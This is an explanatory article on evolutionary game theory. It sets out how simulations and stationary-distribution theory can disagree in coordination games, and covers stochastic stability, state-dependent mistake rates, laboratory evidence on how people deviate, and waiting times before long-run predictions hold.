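# Finite simulations and long-run theory in evolutionary game dynamics: when their predictions agree

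## Games played by populations, and two ways to predict them

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members play the same game repeatedly and adjust what they do by simple rules. It began in biology, where animals inherit their strategies and success means offspring, and social scientists then adopted it to study people, who learn, copy one another and make mistakes. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* lists among its applications the behaviour of drivers on a road network, the choice between technical standards and the design of decentralised control systems. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Classical game theory, which assumes perfectly rational players, often gives no firm reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Part of the appeal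 of evolutionary game theory is that a model of how ordinary agents adjust sometimes provides such a reason.

Two common ways to predict the behavior of such a model, simulating it and calculating its long-run behavior, can disagree completely. Take 100 agents who use one of two conventions, A or B, and who all start at B. At each step, one random agent reconsiders. With probability 95 percent it chooses the convention with the higher payoff against the current population, and with probability 5 percent it chooses the other. For the payoffs used below, the population would spend practically all of an unlimited run near A, and less than one part in 10⁴² of it near B. But anyone who simulates the model will see B in every run. A has the higher payoff only once 34 agents are playing it, all by mistake, and on average that takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ reconsiderations. A computer that performed a billion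 of them a second would need nearly a thousand years. Both predictions are correct, but they describe the process over different spans of time.

### The game

Two agents who both play A get 2 each, two who both play B get 1 each, and two who play different actions get 0. This is a coordination game. Each action is the best reply to itself, so everyone playing A and everyone playing B are both Nash equilibria. If a share x of the population plays A, an agent who meets a random member expects 2x from playing A and 1 − x from playing B. A is the better reply when 2x > 1 − x, which means x > 1/3. Below one third, B is the better reply, so no one in a population that has settled on B has a reason to switch, although everyone would get twice as much if they all played A.

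A is also the *risk-dominant* strategy, meaning the better reply when the opponent is equally likely to play either strategy. Against such an opponent, A earns 1 on average and B earns ½. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) give the general test in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. If a is the payoff of A against A, b of A against B, c of B against A and d of B against B, then A is risk-dominant if a − c > d − b. An agent loses a − c, here 2, by playing B against an A-player, and d − b, here 1, by playing A against a B-player. The tipping point is (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)), which is again one third. A strategy is risk-dominant exactly when it needs less than half the population playing it to become the better reply.

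Risk dominance is easy to confuse with *payoff dominance*, which means that one equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff than the other. The two coincide in the A/B game, but not always in the Stag Hunt. In Sandholm's version, hunting hare gives a payoff of 2 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag gives 3 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Everyone would be better off at Stag, but against an evenly divided population Hare's expected payoff is 2 and Stag's is 1.5, so Hare is risk-dominant.

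### How agents revise, and whom they meet

The *population state* is the number of agents playing each strategy. With 100 agents and two strategies, A and B, there are 101 possible states, from 0 A-players to 100. The *revision rule* determines how an agent who reconsiders picks a strategy, and so how the population moves from one state to another. Most rules in the literature belong to one of three families.

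Under *best response with mistakes*, the agent chooses its best reply to the current state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a strategy at random. With two strategies, a random pick is the best reply half the time, so the agent makes a mistake with probability ε/2. The population of 100 described above has ε = 0.1.

Under *logit choice*, an agent picks each strategy with probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η is a positive number that measures how careless the agents are. Mistakes that lose more payoff are therefore rarer. With η = 0.25, an agent in a population entirely at B picks A about 1.8 percent of the time. When 30 percent of the others play A, the payoffs are nearly equal, 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and the same agent picks A about 40 percent of the time. Under best response with mistakes, the agent would pick A 5 percent of the time in both cases.

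Agents who *imitate* look at another agent and may copy them, usually if that agent has done better. This requires much less of them, since they don't need to know the game's payoffs. But they can only copy strategies that somebody is already playing. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a finite population of pure imitators must therefore eventually become uniform, and then stays uniform unless mutation brings back a lost strategy.

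Imitation can also move the tipping point. *Analysis of these models*, a chapter of an online textbook on agent-based models, studies the same coordination game with agents who compare the payoffs of one match each and copy whoever earned more. A B-player who observes an A-player switches if that A-player met another A, which has probability x. An A-player who observes a B-player switches only if it was itself mismatched and the B-player met another B, which in a large population has probability (1 − x)². The two flows balance where x = (1 − x)², at about 38.2 percent. So with the same payoffs, a large population with 35 percent playing A drifts towards A if its members choose best replies and towards B if they imitate.

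The *noise level* is how often agents depart from what their revision rule would choose without error. It appears as ε in the first rule, η in logit choice and a mutation rate under imitation. Modellers also choose, sometimes with little comment, whether agents revise one at a time or all at once. Szabó and Fáth stress that in spatial models the two schemes produce fundamentally different patterns.

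Everything so far assumes a *well-mixed population*, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other. On a *network*, each agent meets only its neighbours, so its choice depends on what they play. If agents stand in a ring and play with the two on either side, one A-playing neighbour is enough to make A the better reply, even if the other 98 agents all play B. The number of A-players no longer fully describes the state, because their positions also matter. A network of 100 agents has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰, compared with 101 for the well-mixed population.

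### The Markov chain and its stationary distribution

Once the game, the revision rule, the noise level and the number of agents are fixed, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A process with this property is called a *Markov chain*. If ten agents in the population of 100 play A, the count rises to 11 when one of the 90 B-players reconsiders and chooses A by mistake (probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). It falls to 9 when one of the ten A-players reconsiders and correctly chooses B (0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095). Otherwise it stays at 10.

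Without mistakes, a population at A or B would stay there forever, so the outcome would depend on where it started. Mistakes, however rare, change this in principle because they let the chain get from any state to any other. Such a chain has exactly one *stationary distribution*, which gives the fraction of time the process spends in each state over an infinite run, wherever it starts. Sandholm also interprets it as the probability of finding the process in each state at a very distant date.

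For two strategies and one revision at a time, the calculation is short. The count of A-players moves by single steps, so in the stationary distribution the flow upward between two neighbouring states must equal the flow downward:

μ(j) × (chance of a step from j to j + 1) = μ(j + 1) × (chance of a step from j + 1 to j),

where μ(j) is the share of time with j agents at A. Multiplying these ratios from one end to the other yields the whole distribution. In the population of 100, correct choices are 19 times as likely as errors (0.95 against 0.05). On the way from all-B to all-A, 33 steps run against the better reply and each of them divides the weight by 19. One step at the tipping point is neutral, and the remaining 66 multiply it by 19. (The numbers of agents available to switch also enter each ratio, but they cancel over the whole journey.) All-A therefore weighs 19³³ times as much as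 all-B, which is about 10⁴². The distribution has two peaks, around 5 and around 95 A-players, and their weights stand in the same proportion.

The lopsidedness arises because both escapes are very rare, and escape from A takes a longer run of mistakes than escape from B. Even a small difference in the number of mistakes makes one escape far more likely than the other. The favored convention need not be the one with the higher payoff. For the Stag Hunt with 100 agents and ε = 0.1, Sandholm finds nearly all the weight on states where at least 88 agents hunt hare, although all of them would get a higher payoff if everyone hunted stag.

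The prediction also depends on the revision rule. Sandholm works out a variant in which the payoff to Hare is still 2 but the payoff to Stag is 7 times the square of the share of stag hunters. Best response with mistakes again leads to Hare. Logit choice with η = 0.25 puts virtually all the weight on the state where all 100 hunt stag, because abandoning Stag in that game means a large loss of payoff, and logit agents seldom make mistakes that large. Theorists often sharpen such results by letting the noise go to zero, and they call the states that keep positive weight *stochastically stable*.

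### What a simulation run is

A simulation run is one sample path of the chain. The programmer sets the population size, noise level, starting state and stopping time, and the computer draws the random events one after another. The starting state and stopping time can determine what a run shows, but the stationary distribution depends on neither. If the population of 100 starts with 40 agents at A instead of none, practically every run will be near A within a few hundred revisions.

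Runs with the same settings differ by chance, so researchers run each simulation many times. One experiment in the textbook chapter used 1,000 runs of the imitation model, with no noise and 1,000 agents split evenly between the two strategies at the start. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the average share at any moment is well below 0.01. For small populations, researchers can instead compute the probabilities exactly by repeatedly multiplying the starting distribution by the chain's table of transition probabilities. With 100 imitators and an even start, the probability that all of them play the better strategy after 500 revisions is about 6.66 percent.

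Adding runs gives a better estimate of where the process is at the stopping time, but it does not make the runs longer. In the population that starts at B, a million runs of a million revisions each would have roughly one chance in thirty million of containing even a single crossing to A. If all those runs agreed, a researcher would know a great deal about the first million revisions but could still be wrong about the stationary distribution. A single run that was long enough would reveal that distribution, because the share of time it spends in each state converges to the stationary distribution, but the run required can be very long.

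### Four horizons

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) divide these spans of time into four and argue that each needs its own method of analysis. *Analysis of these models* gives numerical values for them using a different game, Hawk–Dove. Two Doves get 2 each, two Hawks get 0 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 3 and the Dove gets 1. There are 30 agents, 28 of whom start as Hawks. They imitate whoever did better, and the noise level is 10⁻¹⁰.

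| Horizon | What the population does | What governs it | The Hawk–Dove example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Stays close to where it began | The starting state | 28 Hawks, 2 Doves |
| Medium run | Moves as agents respond to payoffs | Payoffs and revision rule, through the expected motion of the shares (the *mean dynamic*) | Up to about 390 revisions: the share of Hawks falls towards one half |
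| Long run | Reaches an equilibrium and lingers around it | Which equilibrium the mean dynamic leads to from the start; chance fluctuations around it | From about 390 to about 10⁷ revisions: roughly half Hawks |
| Ultralong run | Visits each equilibrium with a definite frequency | The relative odds of rare escapes, and so the noise | From about 10¹⁰ revisions: nearly always all Hawks |

The last entry results from imitation in a small population, even though Hawks do badly among Hawks. A lone Hawk meets only Doves, earns 3 and has no reason to switch, so imitation cannot eliminate Hawks. But a lone Dove may see and copy the one Hawk that has just profited from meeting it, which leaves only Hawks. After that, only a mistake can bring Doves back, and at this noise level the average wait for one is 2 × 10¹⁰ revisions.

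The starting state matters through the first three horizons. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the mean dynamic leads to it, and the long-run outcome is the equilibrium whose basin contains the starting state. The starting state becomes irrelevant only in the ultralong run, when random shocks have moved the population between basins often enough. The hundred agents who begin at B are thus at B in the long run and at A in the ultralong run. Binmore and Samuelson study the ultralong run, and they concede that the interest of their results depends on how long one has to wait for them.

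These names vary between authors. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), a founding paper usually cited with Kandori's name first, uses "long-run equilibrium" for one that survives when mutations never stop. Binmore and Samuelson note that this is their *ultralong*-run equilibrium. Sandholm calls the same horizon the "very long run". Szabó and Fáth introduce "long run behavior" in terms of the fixed points and cycles of the dynamics, which is close to Binmore and Samuelson's long run. A reader can usually tell which sense applies by checking whether the predicted outcome still depends on the starting state.

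## Stochastic stability: the very-long-run prediction and its premises

A state s is *stochastically stable* if its weight μ(s) in the stationary distribution has a limit greater than zero as the noise level ε goes to zero. In that limit, all the weight usually goes to one convention, which a modeller can identify by counting mistakes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990, and two 1993 papers used it to choose between equilibria. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, a single population adjusts to its own recent behaviour. In Young's model, from *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players choose best replies to an incomplete record of earlier play. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) explains that Young's model was meant for interactions between different groups, such as buyers and sellers, with one player from each group taking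 part in each round. Both models lead to the risk-dominant convention in coordination games with two strategies.

### Counting mistakes

When mistakes are very rare, the population in the A/B game spends nearly all its time at all-A or all-B, so the stationary distribution depends on how easily it leaves each state.

Leaving all-B takes 34 mistakes, after which correct choices take the population the rest of the way. Leaving all-A takes 67, because B becomes the better reply once only 33 agents still play A. Each mistake has probability ε/2. For small ε, the chance of escaping from B is therefore roughly proportional to (ε/2)³⁴, and the chance of escaping from A to (ε/2)⁶⁷. Over an unlimited run the population must leave A as often as it leaves B, so the time spent at each convention is inversely proportional to the chance of leaving it:

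time at A / time at B ≈ (ε/2)³⁴ / (ε/2)⁶⁷ = (2/ε)³³.

The exact calculation for ε = 0.1 gave the same exponent. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the exact ratio from about 10⁴² to about 10⁵². The ratio grows without bound as ε goes to zero, so all-A is the only stochastically stable state.

If every agent reconsiders in every period, the 34 mistakes have to coincide. If agents reconsider one at a time, the mistakes have to accumulate faster than correct choices undo them. The count is the same in both cases. (A modeller who leaves agents out of the population they respond to may get 33 and 66 instead, which doesn't change the difference.)

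The higher payoff at A affects stochastic stability only by moving the tipping point. In the Stag Hunt with 100 agents, it takes 67 mistakes to move the population from all-Hare to Stag and only 34 to move it back, so Hare is stochastically stable despite its lower payoff.

### Games with more than two conventions

With three or more conventions, the easiest way from one to another may pass through a third. The general method, which economists took from the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, starts from the *resistance* between each pair of conventions, the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population from one to the other. Suppose that a game has three conventions, X, Y and Z, with these resistances:

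| | To X | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| From X | – | 30 | 70 |
| From Y | 35 | – | 30 |
| From Z | 80 | 40 | – |

A *tree* rooted at a convention has one arrow out of every other convention, and following the arrows always leads to the root. Each tree's total is the sum of the resistances along its arrows. The lowest total is 60 for trees rooted at Z (from X to Y and from Y to Z), 70 for Y (from X to Y and from Z to Y) and 75 for X (from Z to Y and from Y to X). The convention with the lowest total, here Z, is stochastically stable. As ε goes to zero, the time spent at Y relative to Z shrinks in proportion to ε¹⁰, where the exponent is the difference between their lowest totals.

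The number of trees grows very quickly with the number of conventions, and ten conventions give 100 million trees for each root. The economist Glenn Ellison found a shortcut that often avoids the need to compare trees, and Weidenholzer uses it throughout his survey. The *radius* of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the population out of its basin of attraction. The *coradius* is the number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from wherever it is hardest to reach. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable. In the A/B game, all-A has a radius of 67 and a coradius of 34, so it is stochastically stable.

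In the three-convention example this test is inconclusive. Z has a radius of 40, but reaching it from X takes 60 mistakes, 30 to get to Y and 30 more to get to Z. Ellison's *modified coradius* subtracts the radius of each convention at which the population can stop on the way. Y has a radius of 30, so the modified coradius of Z is 60 − 30 = 30. That is less than 40, so Z passes the modified test. A population that has reached Y can stay there until another 30 mistakes happen together, so it doesn't need 60 in one run. Ellison compares this to a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens much faster if an intermediate creature with a flap of skin can survive. The modified coradius also gives a bound on the waiting time.

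### From "stochastically stable" to "expect to see it"

These results concern the limit of a model. Someone who uses them to forecast that a particular population will be found at A also relies on five premises:

1. Mistakes persist. If agents stop making them, the population remains at whichever convention it has reached. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, cite a model by Lawrence Blume in which the mistake rate in a state falls quickly each time the process visits it. Several long-run outcomes are then possible.
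2. The environment stays constant. The payoffs, the population and the available strategies must remain the same for as long as the forecast needs to come true.
3. Mistakes follow the assumed rule. A small error about how people make mistakes can change the result.
4. The noise level is near its limit. In the A/B game this requires little. Even ten agents with ε = 0.4 spend almost 99 percent of their time in states where A is the better reply. But above ε = 2/3, mistakes alone keep more than a third of a large population at A, and B is no longer a convention at all.
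5. The horizon exceeds the waiting time. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 in the population of 100 that starts at B multiplies the average wait for A by nearly three billion.

The last two premises conflict, because lower noise makes the prediction sharper and the wait longer.

A constant environment also rules out new options, even ones that no sensible agent would choose. Weidenholzer illustrates this with a result by Kim and Wong. Two A-players get 3 each, two B-players get 4 each, and when A meets B, the A-player gets 2 and the B-player nothing. With 101 agents and only these two strategies, 40 mistakes lead from B to A and 60 lead back, so A is stochastically stable. An added strategy C gives its user −3W against everyone, and meeting a C-player gives an A-player −2W and a B-player −W. If W is greater than 297, one agent who plays C by mistake in a population at A makes B the better reply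 for everyone else. A single mistake then leads from A to B, and B is stochastically stable. The losses in this example are far larger than the other payoffs, and a larger population would need even larger losses for a single mistake to suffice. With moderate losses, a small but fixed share of the population has to choose C.

### Mistake rates that depend on the state

The method of counting mistakes treats all mistakes as equally likely, whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman argue that the usual explanations of mistakes don't support this assumption. If mistakes are experiments, people should experiment less when they are earning a lot or have long experience, and if mistakes are calculation errors, people should make more of them in complicated situations.

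In Bergin and Lipman's example, two players of action 1 get 8 each and two players of action 2 get 6 each. When the actions differ, the player of action 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Action 2 is the better reply once more than two fifths of the population play it, so it is risk-dominant, and with a uniform mistake rate everyone playing 2 is stochastically stable. But when everyone plays 1, nobody has much reason to experiment, since they all get the highest payoff in the game. Bergin and Lipman therefore let the mistake rate be ε where action 2 is the better reply and ε^α where action 1 is. In a large population of N agents, leaving action 1 takes about 2N/5 mistakes, which together have a probability of about ε^(2αN/5). Leaving action 2 takes about 3N/5 mistakes, with a probability of about ε^(3N/5). If α is above 3/2, action 1 is harder to leave, and everyone playing 1 becomes stochastically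 stable instead.

Bergin and Lipman also prove a much more general result. For any outcome that is possible in the long run without mistakes, including any division of time between two conventions, there are arbitrarily small mistake rates that bring the stationary distribution as close to that outcome as one likes. This holds for any model of how mistakes affect behaviour that meets a few weak conditions. So the assumption about how mistake rates vary between states singles out an equilibrium, and the presence of small mistakes alone does not. Bergin and Lipman don't argue for any particular pattern of variation, but conclude that theorists need a model of why mistakes happen.

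The reversal requires the mistake rates to go to zero at different speeds. Bergin and Lipman note that if the rates are constant multiples of one another, the usual count of mistakes still identifies the stochastically stable states. Weidenholzer's illustration is misleading because it describes agents as making mistakes "twice as often" at the risk-dominant convention, but uses the rates ε and ε². A factor of two would not change which convention is selected in the limit.

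This distinction doesn't help much for a population with a given noise level. Take the Stag Hunt with 100 agents who reconsider one at a time. Suppose they make mistakes 5 percent of the time when Hare is the better reply and 0.25 percent of the time when Stag is. The exact stationary distribution then has about 80 percent of its weight on states where Stag is the better reply. The lower rate, 0.25 percent, is both a twentieth of 5 percent and its square. If the ratio stays at twenty as both rates go to zero, Hare is stochastically stable, because it takes 34 mistakes to leave Stag and 67 to leave Hare. If the lower rate stays the square of the higher one, each mistake at Stag counts double, so leaving Stag counts as 68 mistakes against 67 for leaving Hare, and Stag is stochastically stable. The population's actual mistake rates are the same in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer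 either limit.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

Perhaps mistakes depend on the state only because some of them cost more than others. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, studies rules of this kind for games with two strategies. At a low noise level η, the chance of choosing a strategy that pays d less than the best one is roughly exp(−c(d)/η). The *cost function* c describes how much less likely a mistake becomes as the loss grows:

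- For uniform mistakes, c(d) = 1. The size of the loss makes no difference.
- For logit choice, c(d) = d.
- For *probit choice*, c(d) = d²/4. Here agents add a normally distributed error with variance η to each payoff and choose the strategy that then looks best. Large losses are even less likely than under logit choice.

To compare two conventions, one adds up the values of c for the mistakes needed to get from each convention to the tipping point. In a large population this sum becomes an integral of c over the convention's basin of attraction. The convention with the larger total is harder to leave and is stochastically stable. For uniform mistakes the total is the width of the basin, so the comparison reduces to counting mistakes. Sandholm compares an escape to swimming upstream. Under uniform mistakes the current is equally strong everywhere, so only the distance matters, but under logit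 choice the strength of the current matters too.

In the A/B game, the payoff difference between A and B is 3x − 1 when a share x of the population plays A. The table compares this game with one of Sandholm's examples, using illustrative payoffs. In his example, strategy 0's payoff is 1 higher than strategy 1's when fewer than two thirds of the population play strategy 1. Otherwise, strategy 1's payoff is 1.5 higher.

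| Total cost of leaving | Uniform mistakes | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, in the A/B game | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| A, in the A/B game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Strategy 0, in Sandholm's example | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Strategy 1, in Sandholm's example | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

All three rules select A in the A/B game. In Sandholm's example, uniform mistakes and logit choice select strategy 0, but probit choice selects strategy 1. If the advantage of strategy 1 rises from 1.5 to above 2, logit choice also selects strategy 1, and only uniform mistakes still select strategy 0. Sandholm also constructs a game with three candidate states in which each rule selects a different one.

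In the Stag Hunt variant where logit choice led to Stag, the same calculation gives a total logit cost of 1.05 for leaving Stag and 0.71 for leaving Hare, even though Hare has the wider basin (0.53 against 0.47).

Sandholm identifies exactly when the choice among such rules doesn't affect the prediction. A strategy is *stochastically dominant* if, for every a ≥ 0, it leads by more than a in at least as large a set of states as the other strategy does. Risk dominance requires this only at a = 0. Coordination on a strategy is stochastically stable under every noisy best-response rule he considers if and only if the strategy is stochastically dominant. (If the strategy is only weakly dominant, the two conventions may tie.) In the A/B game, A leads by more than ½ in half of all states and B in only a sixth, and A also comes out ahead for every other amount. In the example from the table, strategy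 0 leads in more states but never by more than 1, while strategy 1 leads by more than 1 in a third of all states. Neither strategy is stochastically dominant, so the prediction depends on the rule.

When agents meet at random to play a two-player game, their expected payoffs are linear in the population shares. Sandholm shows that risk dominance and stochastic dominance are then equivalent. So if the A/B population makes noisy best responses, the very-long-run prediction is the same whether its mistakes are uniform, logit or probit.

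This result doesn't resolve Bergin and Lipman's objection, though. Under all of Sandholm's rules, the chance of a mistake depends on the payoff difference between the two strategies, not on how satisfied agents are with their current payoff. The ordinary Stag Hunt has linear payoffs, so Hare is stochastically stable under all of these rules. But Stag can be stochastically stable instead if people who earn 3 at Stag experiment much less than people who earn 2 at Hare.

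### How people make mistakes in the laboratory

Experiments cannot run for an unlimited time, but they can show how often, and when, people depart from their best reply. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016), 240 students in Hong Kong played a coordination game in 12 sessions of 20 people and 200 rounds each. Players were split into two groups, A and B, and chose between two actions, a and b. They earned points only from those who chose the same action, and group A earned more from coordinating on a, while group B earned more from coordinating on b. In the first of three versions, with 11 players in group A and 9 in group B, members of group A could earn up to 57 points from a and 43 from b, and members of group B up to 33 from a and 67 from b. Each version had three equilibria, in which everyone chose a, everyone chose b, or each group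 chose its preferred action.

The long-run prediction in this game depends on the form of people's mistakes. With uniform mistakes, the stochastically stable state is everyone playing b in Game 1 and everyone playing a in Games 2 and 3. Logit choice changes the prediction for Game 3 to everyone playing b. If people deviate only towards their own group's favourite, the prediction is everyone playing b in all three games.

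More than 92 percent of choices were best replies to the previous round. The design may have contributed to this, as Lim and Neary acknowledge, because players saw results only from the last round and usually had ten seconds to choose. The remaining choices were far from uniform:

| Share of choices that were not best replies (percent) | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | 10.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
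| Group A, when a was the best reply | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| Group B, when a was the best reply | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.8 |
| Group A, when b was the best reply | 15.8 | 78.6 | 12.6 |
| Group B, when b was the best reply | 9.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who had deviated in the previous round | 53.2 | 45.6 | 55.9 |
| Players who had not | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People deviated much more often when the best reply was the action their group liked less. About half of those who deviated did so again in the next round, and some explained afterwards that they wanted to signal unhappiness with the current state. The standard model instead assumes that deviations are independent mistakes. When the same people keep deviating, a convention is easier to leave because deviations can build up over several rounds.

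The players moved between basins of attraction at least 5 times in every session and 27 times in one. In Game 1, when each group plays its favourite action, 11 people play a, and it takes only three deviations in the same direction to leave the basin. The sessions therefore show that 20 players can leave a shallow basin within 200 rounds, but they aren't evidence that 100 people would make the 34 mistakes needed in the A/B game.

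Lim and Neary also find that the chance of a deviation depended on the payoff from the best reply, but not on the payoff from the deviation. Logit choice implies that both should matter. The results of Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, are closer to logit choice. Their subjects played on networks and chose the best reply 96 percent of the time, and they deviated less often when they would lose more by doing so. Individuals differed in how they deviated, but there was little sign that deviations clustered in time.

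The two experiments gave people different information, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lim and Neary's players knew the payoffs of both groups and saw how many people had chosen each action, so a deviation could serve as a public protest. Mäs and Nax did not tell their players the structure of the network or the other players' payoffs. Lim and Neary add that their own game had 80 possible payoff levels, whereas half of the network treatments had only six, and that having so few levels makes it harder to detect how deviations depend on payoffs. *Conventional Contracts, Intentional behavior and Logit Choice* (Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton, 2018) later studied intentional deviations together with logit choice.

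Neither experiment supports uniform mistakes. This alone does not change the prediction for the A/B game, since logit and probit choice also select A. However, Sandholm's theorem does not cover rules in which the probability of a mistake depends on the payoff of the best reply. If people who earn more deviate less, A becomes even harder to leave, and the prediction for the A/B game is safer than the mistake count suggests. In the Stag Hunt, the same tendency favours Stag over the risk-dominant Hare, but it reverses the selection only if it is strong enough.

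The experiment in Hong Kong also casts some doubt on the premise that mistakes persist. Deviations became rarer over the rounds, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between the round number and the deviation rate. Two hundred rounds are too few to tell whether the rate would have settled at a positive level or continued towards zero. If it fell to zero quickly enough, the population could stay permanently at a convention that is not stochastically stable.

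## Waiting time: how long before the long-run prediction holds

A larger population, like lower noise, makes the long-run prediction sharper but also lengthens the wait before it holds. In a well-mixed population whose members make rare, uniform mistakes, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines how they play over any finite horizon.

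### Ten agents and a hundred

The A/B game shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that in every period all agents reconsider and reply to the shares in the whole population, and each makes a mistake 5 percent of the time. As long as no more than a third of the population plays A, each agent plays A in the next period with probability 5 percent. The number of A-players is therefore an independent binomial draw each period, and the population crosses to A the first time the draw exceeds one third of the population.

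With ten agents, this takes at least four simultaneous mistakes. The chance of that in any one period is

P(4 or more mistakes) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to 10, ≈ 0.00103,

so the average wait is 1/0.00103, or about 972 periods. The way back takes seven simultaneous mistakes and about 12 million periods. Ten agents therefore spend about 99.99 percent of their time at A. The same calculation for larger populations gives:

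| Agents | Mistakes needed to leave B | Average wait to leave B (periods) | Average wait to leave A (periods) | Share of time at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 972 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 7 | 29,500 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 14 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100 | 34 | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁶¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

If a period is a day, ten agents who start at B take less than three years on average to reach A, 20 agents take about 80 years and 40 agents take nearly 670,000 years. So although a large population spends almost all of its time at A in the long run, only a small one is likely to get there from B in a realistic time.

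The growth is exponential because the number of agents who have to err together is a fixed share of the population. A larger population also offers more ways to choose who errs, but this only partly makes up for the extra mistakes. In a large population, the logarithm of the wait rises with each additional agent by about

⅓ ln(⅓ / 0.05) + ⅔ ln(⅔ / 0.95) ≈ 0.396,

which means that each agent multiplies the wait by about 1.49 and ten more agents multiply it by about 50. Rarer mistakes also do more damage in a large population. Halving the mistake rate to 2.5 percent makes the wait 14 times as long for ten agents, whereas for the hundred agents who revised one at a time it made the wait nearly three billion times as long.

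These waits are averages, and individual runs vary widely. The chance of crossing is the same in every period until it happens, so half of all runs with ten agents cross within 674 periods. A researcher who stops each of these runs after 50 periods will find the population still at B in about 95 percent of them, but after 5,000 periods it will be at A in more than 99 percent.

The hundred agents who revised one at a time needed about 3 × 10¹⁷ reconsiderations each to leave B, about a twenty-fifth of the figure in the table. In both cases, each additional agent multiplies the wait by 1.49.

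### Enough noise to remove the trap

The calculation so far assumes that B is an equilibrium the population must escape. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, ask whether the noise has to be low enough for this to be true. With moderate noise, a population might already strongly favour the stochastically stable state and reach it much sooner.

Kreindler and Young study logit choice in a well-mixed population. Let two agents who both play A get 1 + α each, and two who both play B get 1 each, so that α is A's payoff advantage. The A/B game has α = 1. If a share x of the population plays A, an agent who reconsiders picks A with probability

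f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − (2 + α)x) / η]).

When everyone plays B, this equals 1/(1 + e^(1/η)), which Kreindler and Young call the *initial error rate*. It is a convenient measure of noise because it is how often agents depart from B when B is well established.

In a large population, the share of A-players follows the mean dynamic

dx/dt = f(x) − x,

where one unit of time is one revision per agent. The share rises wherever f(x) is above x, falls wherever it is below, and comes to rest where the two are equal. At low noise f has an S-shape and equals x at three points. In the A/B game with η = 0.25, where the initial error rate is 1.8 percent, the mean dynamic rests at 2.4 percent A, at 23.5 percent and at almost 100 percent. The middle point is unstable, so a population that starts at B stays near 2.4 percent until chance carries it past 23.5 percent against the drift. The waiting time is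 then exponential in the population size, as it was with uniform mistakes.

More noise lifts the left-hand part of the curve. The low and middle rest points move towards each other, merge and disappear, which leaves only the high one. The share of A-players then rises from zero on its own, and the time this takes stays bounded however many agents there are.

Kreindler and Young prove that an initial error rate of about 12 percent is enough for this whenever A has any payoff advantage. The hardest case is α = 0, where A has no advantage. The curve then passes through (½, ½) with slope 1/(2η) and is convex to the left of that point, where it therefore lies above its tangent. If the slope is at most 1, the tangent lies on or above the line f(x) = x to the left of ½, so the curve can't meet that line at any share below ½. The slope is at most 1 when η is at least ½, which corresponds to an initial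 error rate of at least 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9 percent. Any positive α raises the curve, and the only remaining rest point is then above ½.

At lower noise, A needs a larger advantage. The critical case is the one where the curve just touches the line, so that f(x) = x and f′(x) = 1 at the same point. Solving these two equations gives the following thresholds:

| Initial error rate | Payoff advantage above which the wait stays bounded |
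|---|---|
| 12 percent or more | Any |
| 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 74 percent |
| 4.3 percent | 100 percent (the A/B game) |
| 2 percent | 290 percent |
| 1 percent | 615 percent |

Kreindler and Young also give a simple upper bound for the thresholds in the second column when the error rate is below 12 percent. The bound is (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2, where β = 1/η. At an initial error rate of 5 percent, it is 81 percent, not far above the exact threshold of 74 percent.

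The wait is short when the initial error rate is above the threshold and can be extremely long when it is below. At an initial error rate of 5 percent, a very large A/B population that starts at B passes the halfway mark after about 13 revisions per agent and reaches 99 percent A after about 17. At 1.8 percent, a population of 100 agents takes about 88,000 revisions per agent to get halfway, and a population of 1,000 takes more than 10³⁷. Kreindler and Young report waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent for initial error rates of about 5 percent. In their computations, finite populations were faster than the infinite-population limit, which they tentatively attribute to larger chance fluctuations in small groups.

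Close to the threshold, the wait is bounded but can still be long. The curve then lies just above the line, which creates a bottleneck that the population passes through slowly. Kreindler and Young show that the time in the bottleneck grows with the inverse square root of the distance to the threshold, so if A's advantage is a hundred times closer to its critical value, the passage takes about ten times as long.

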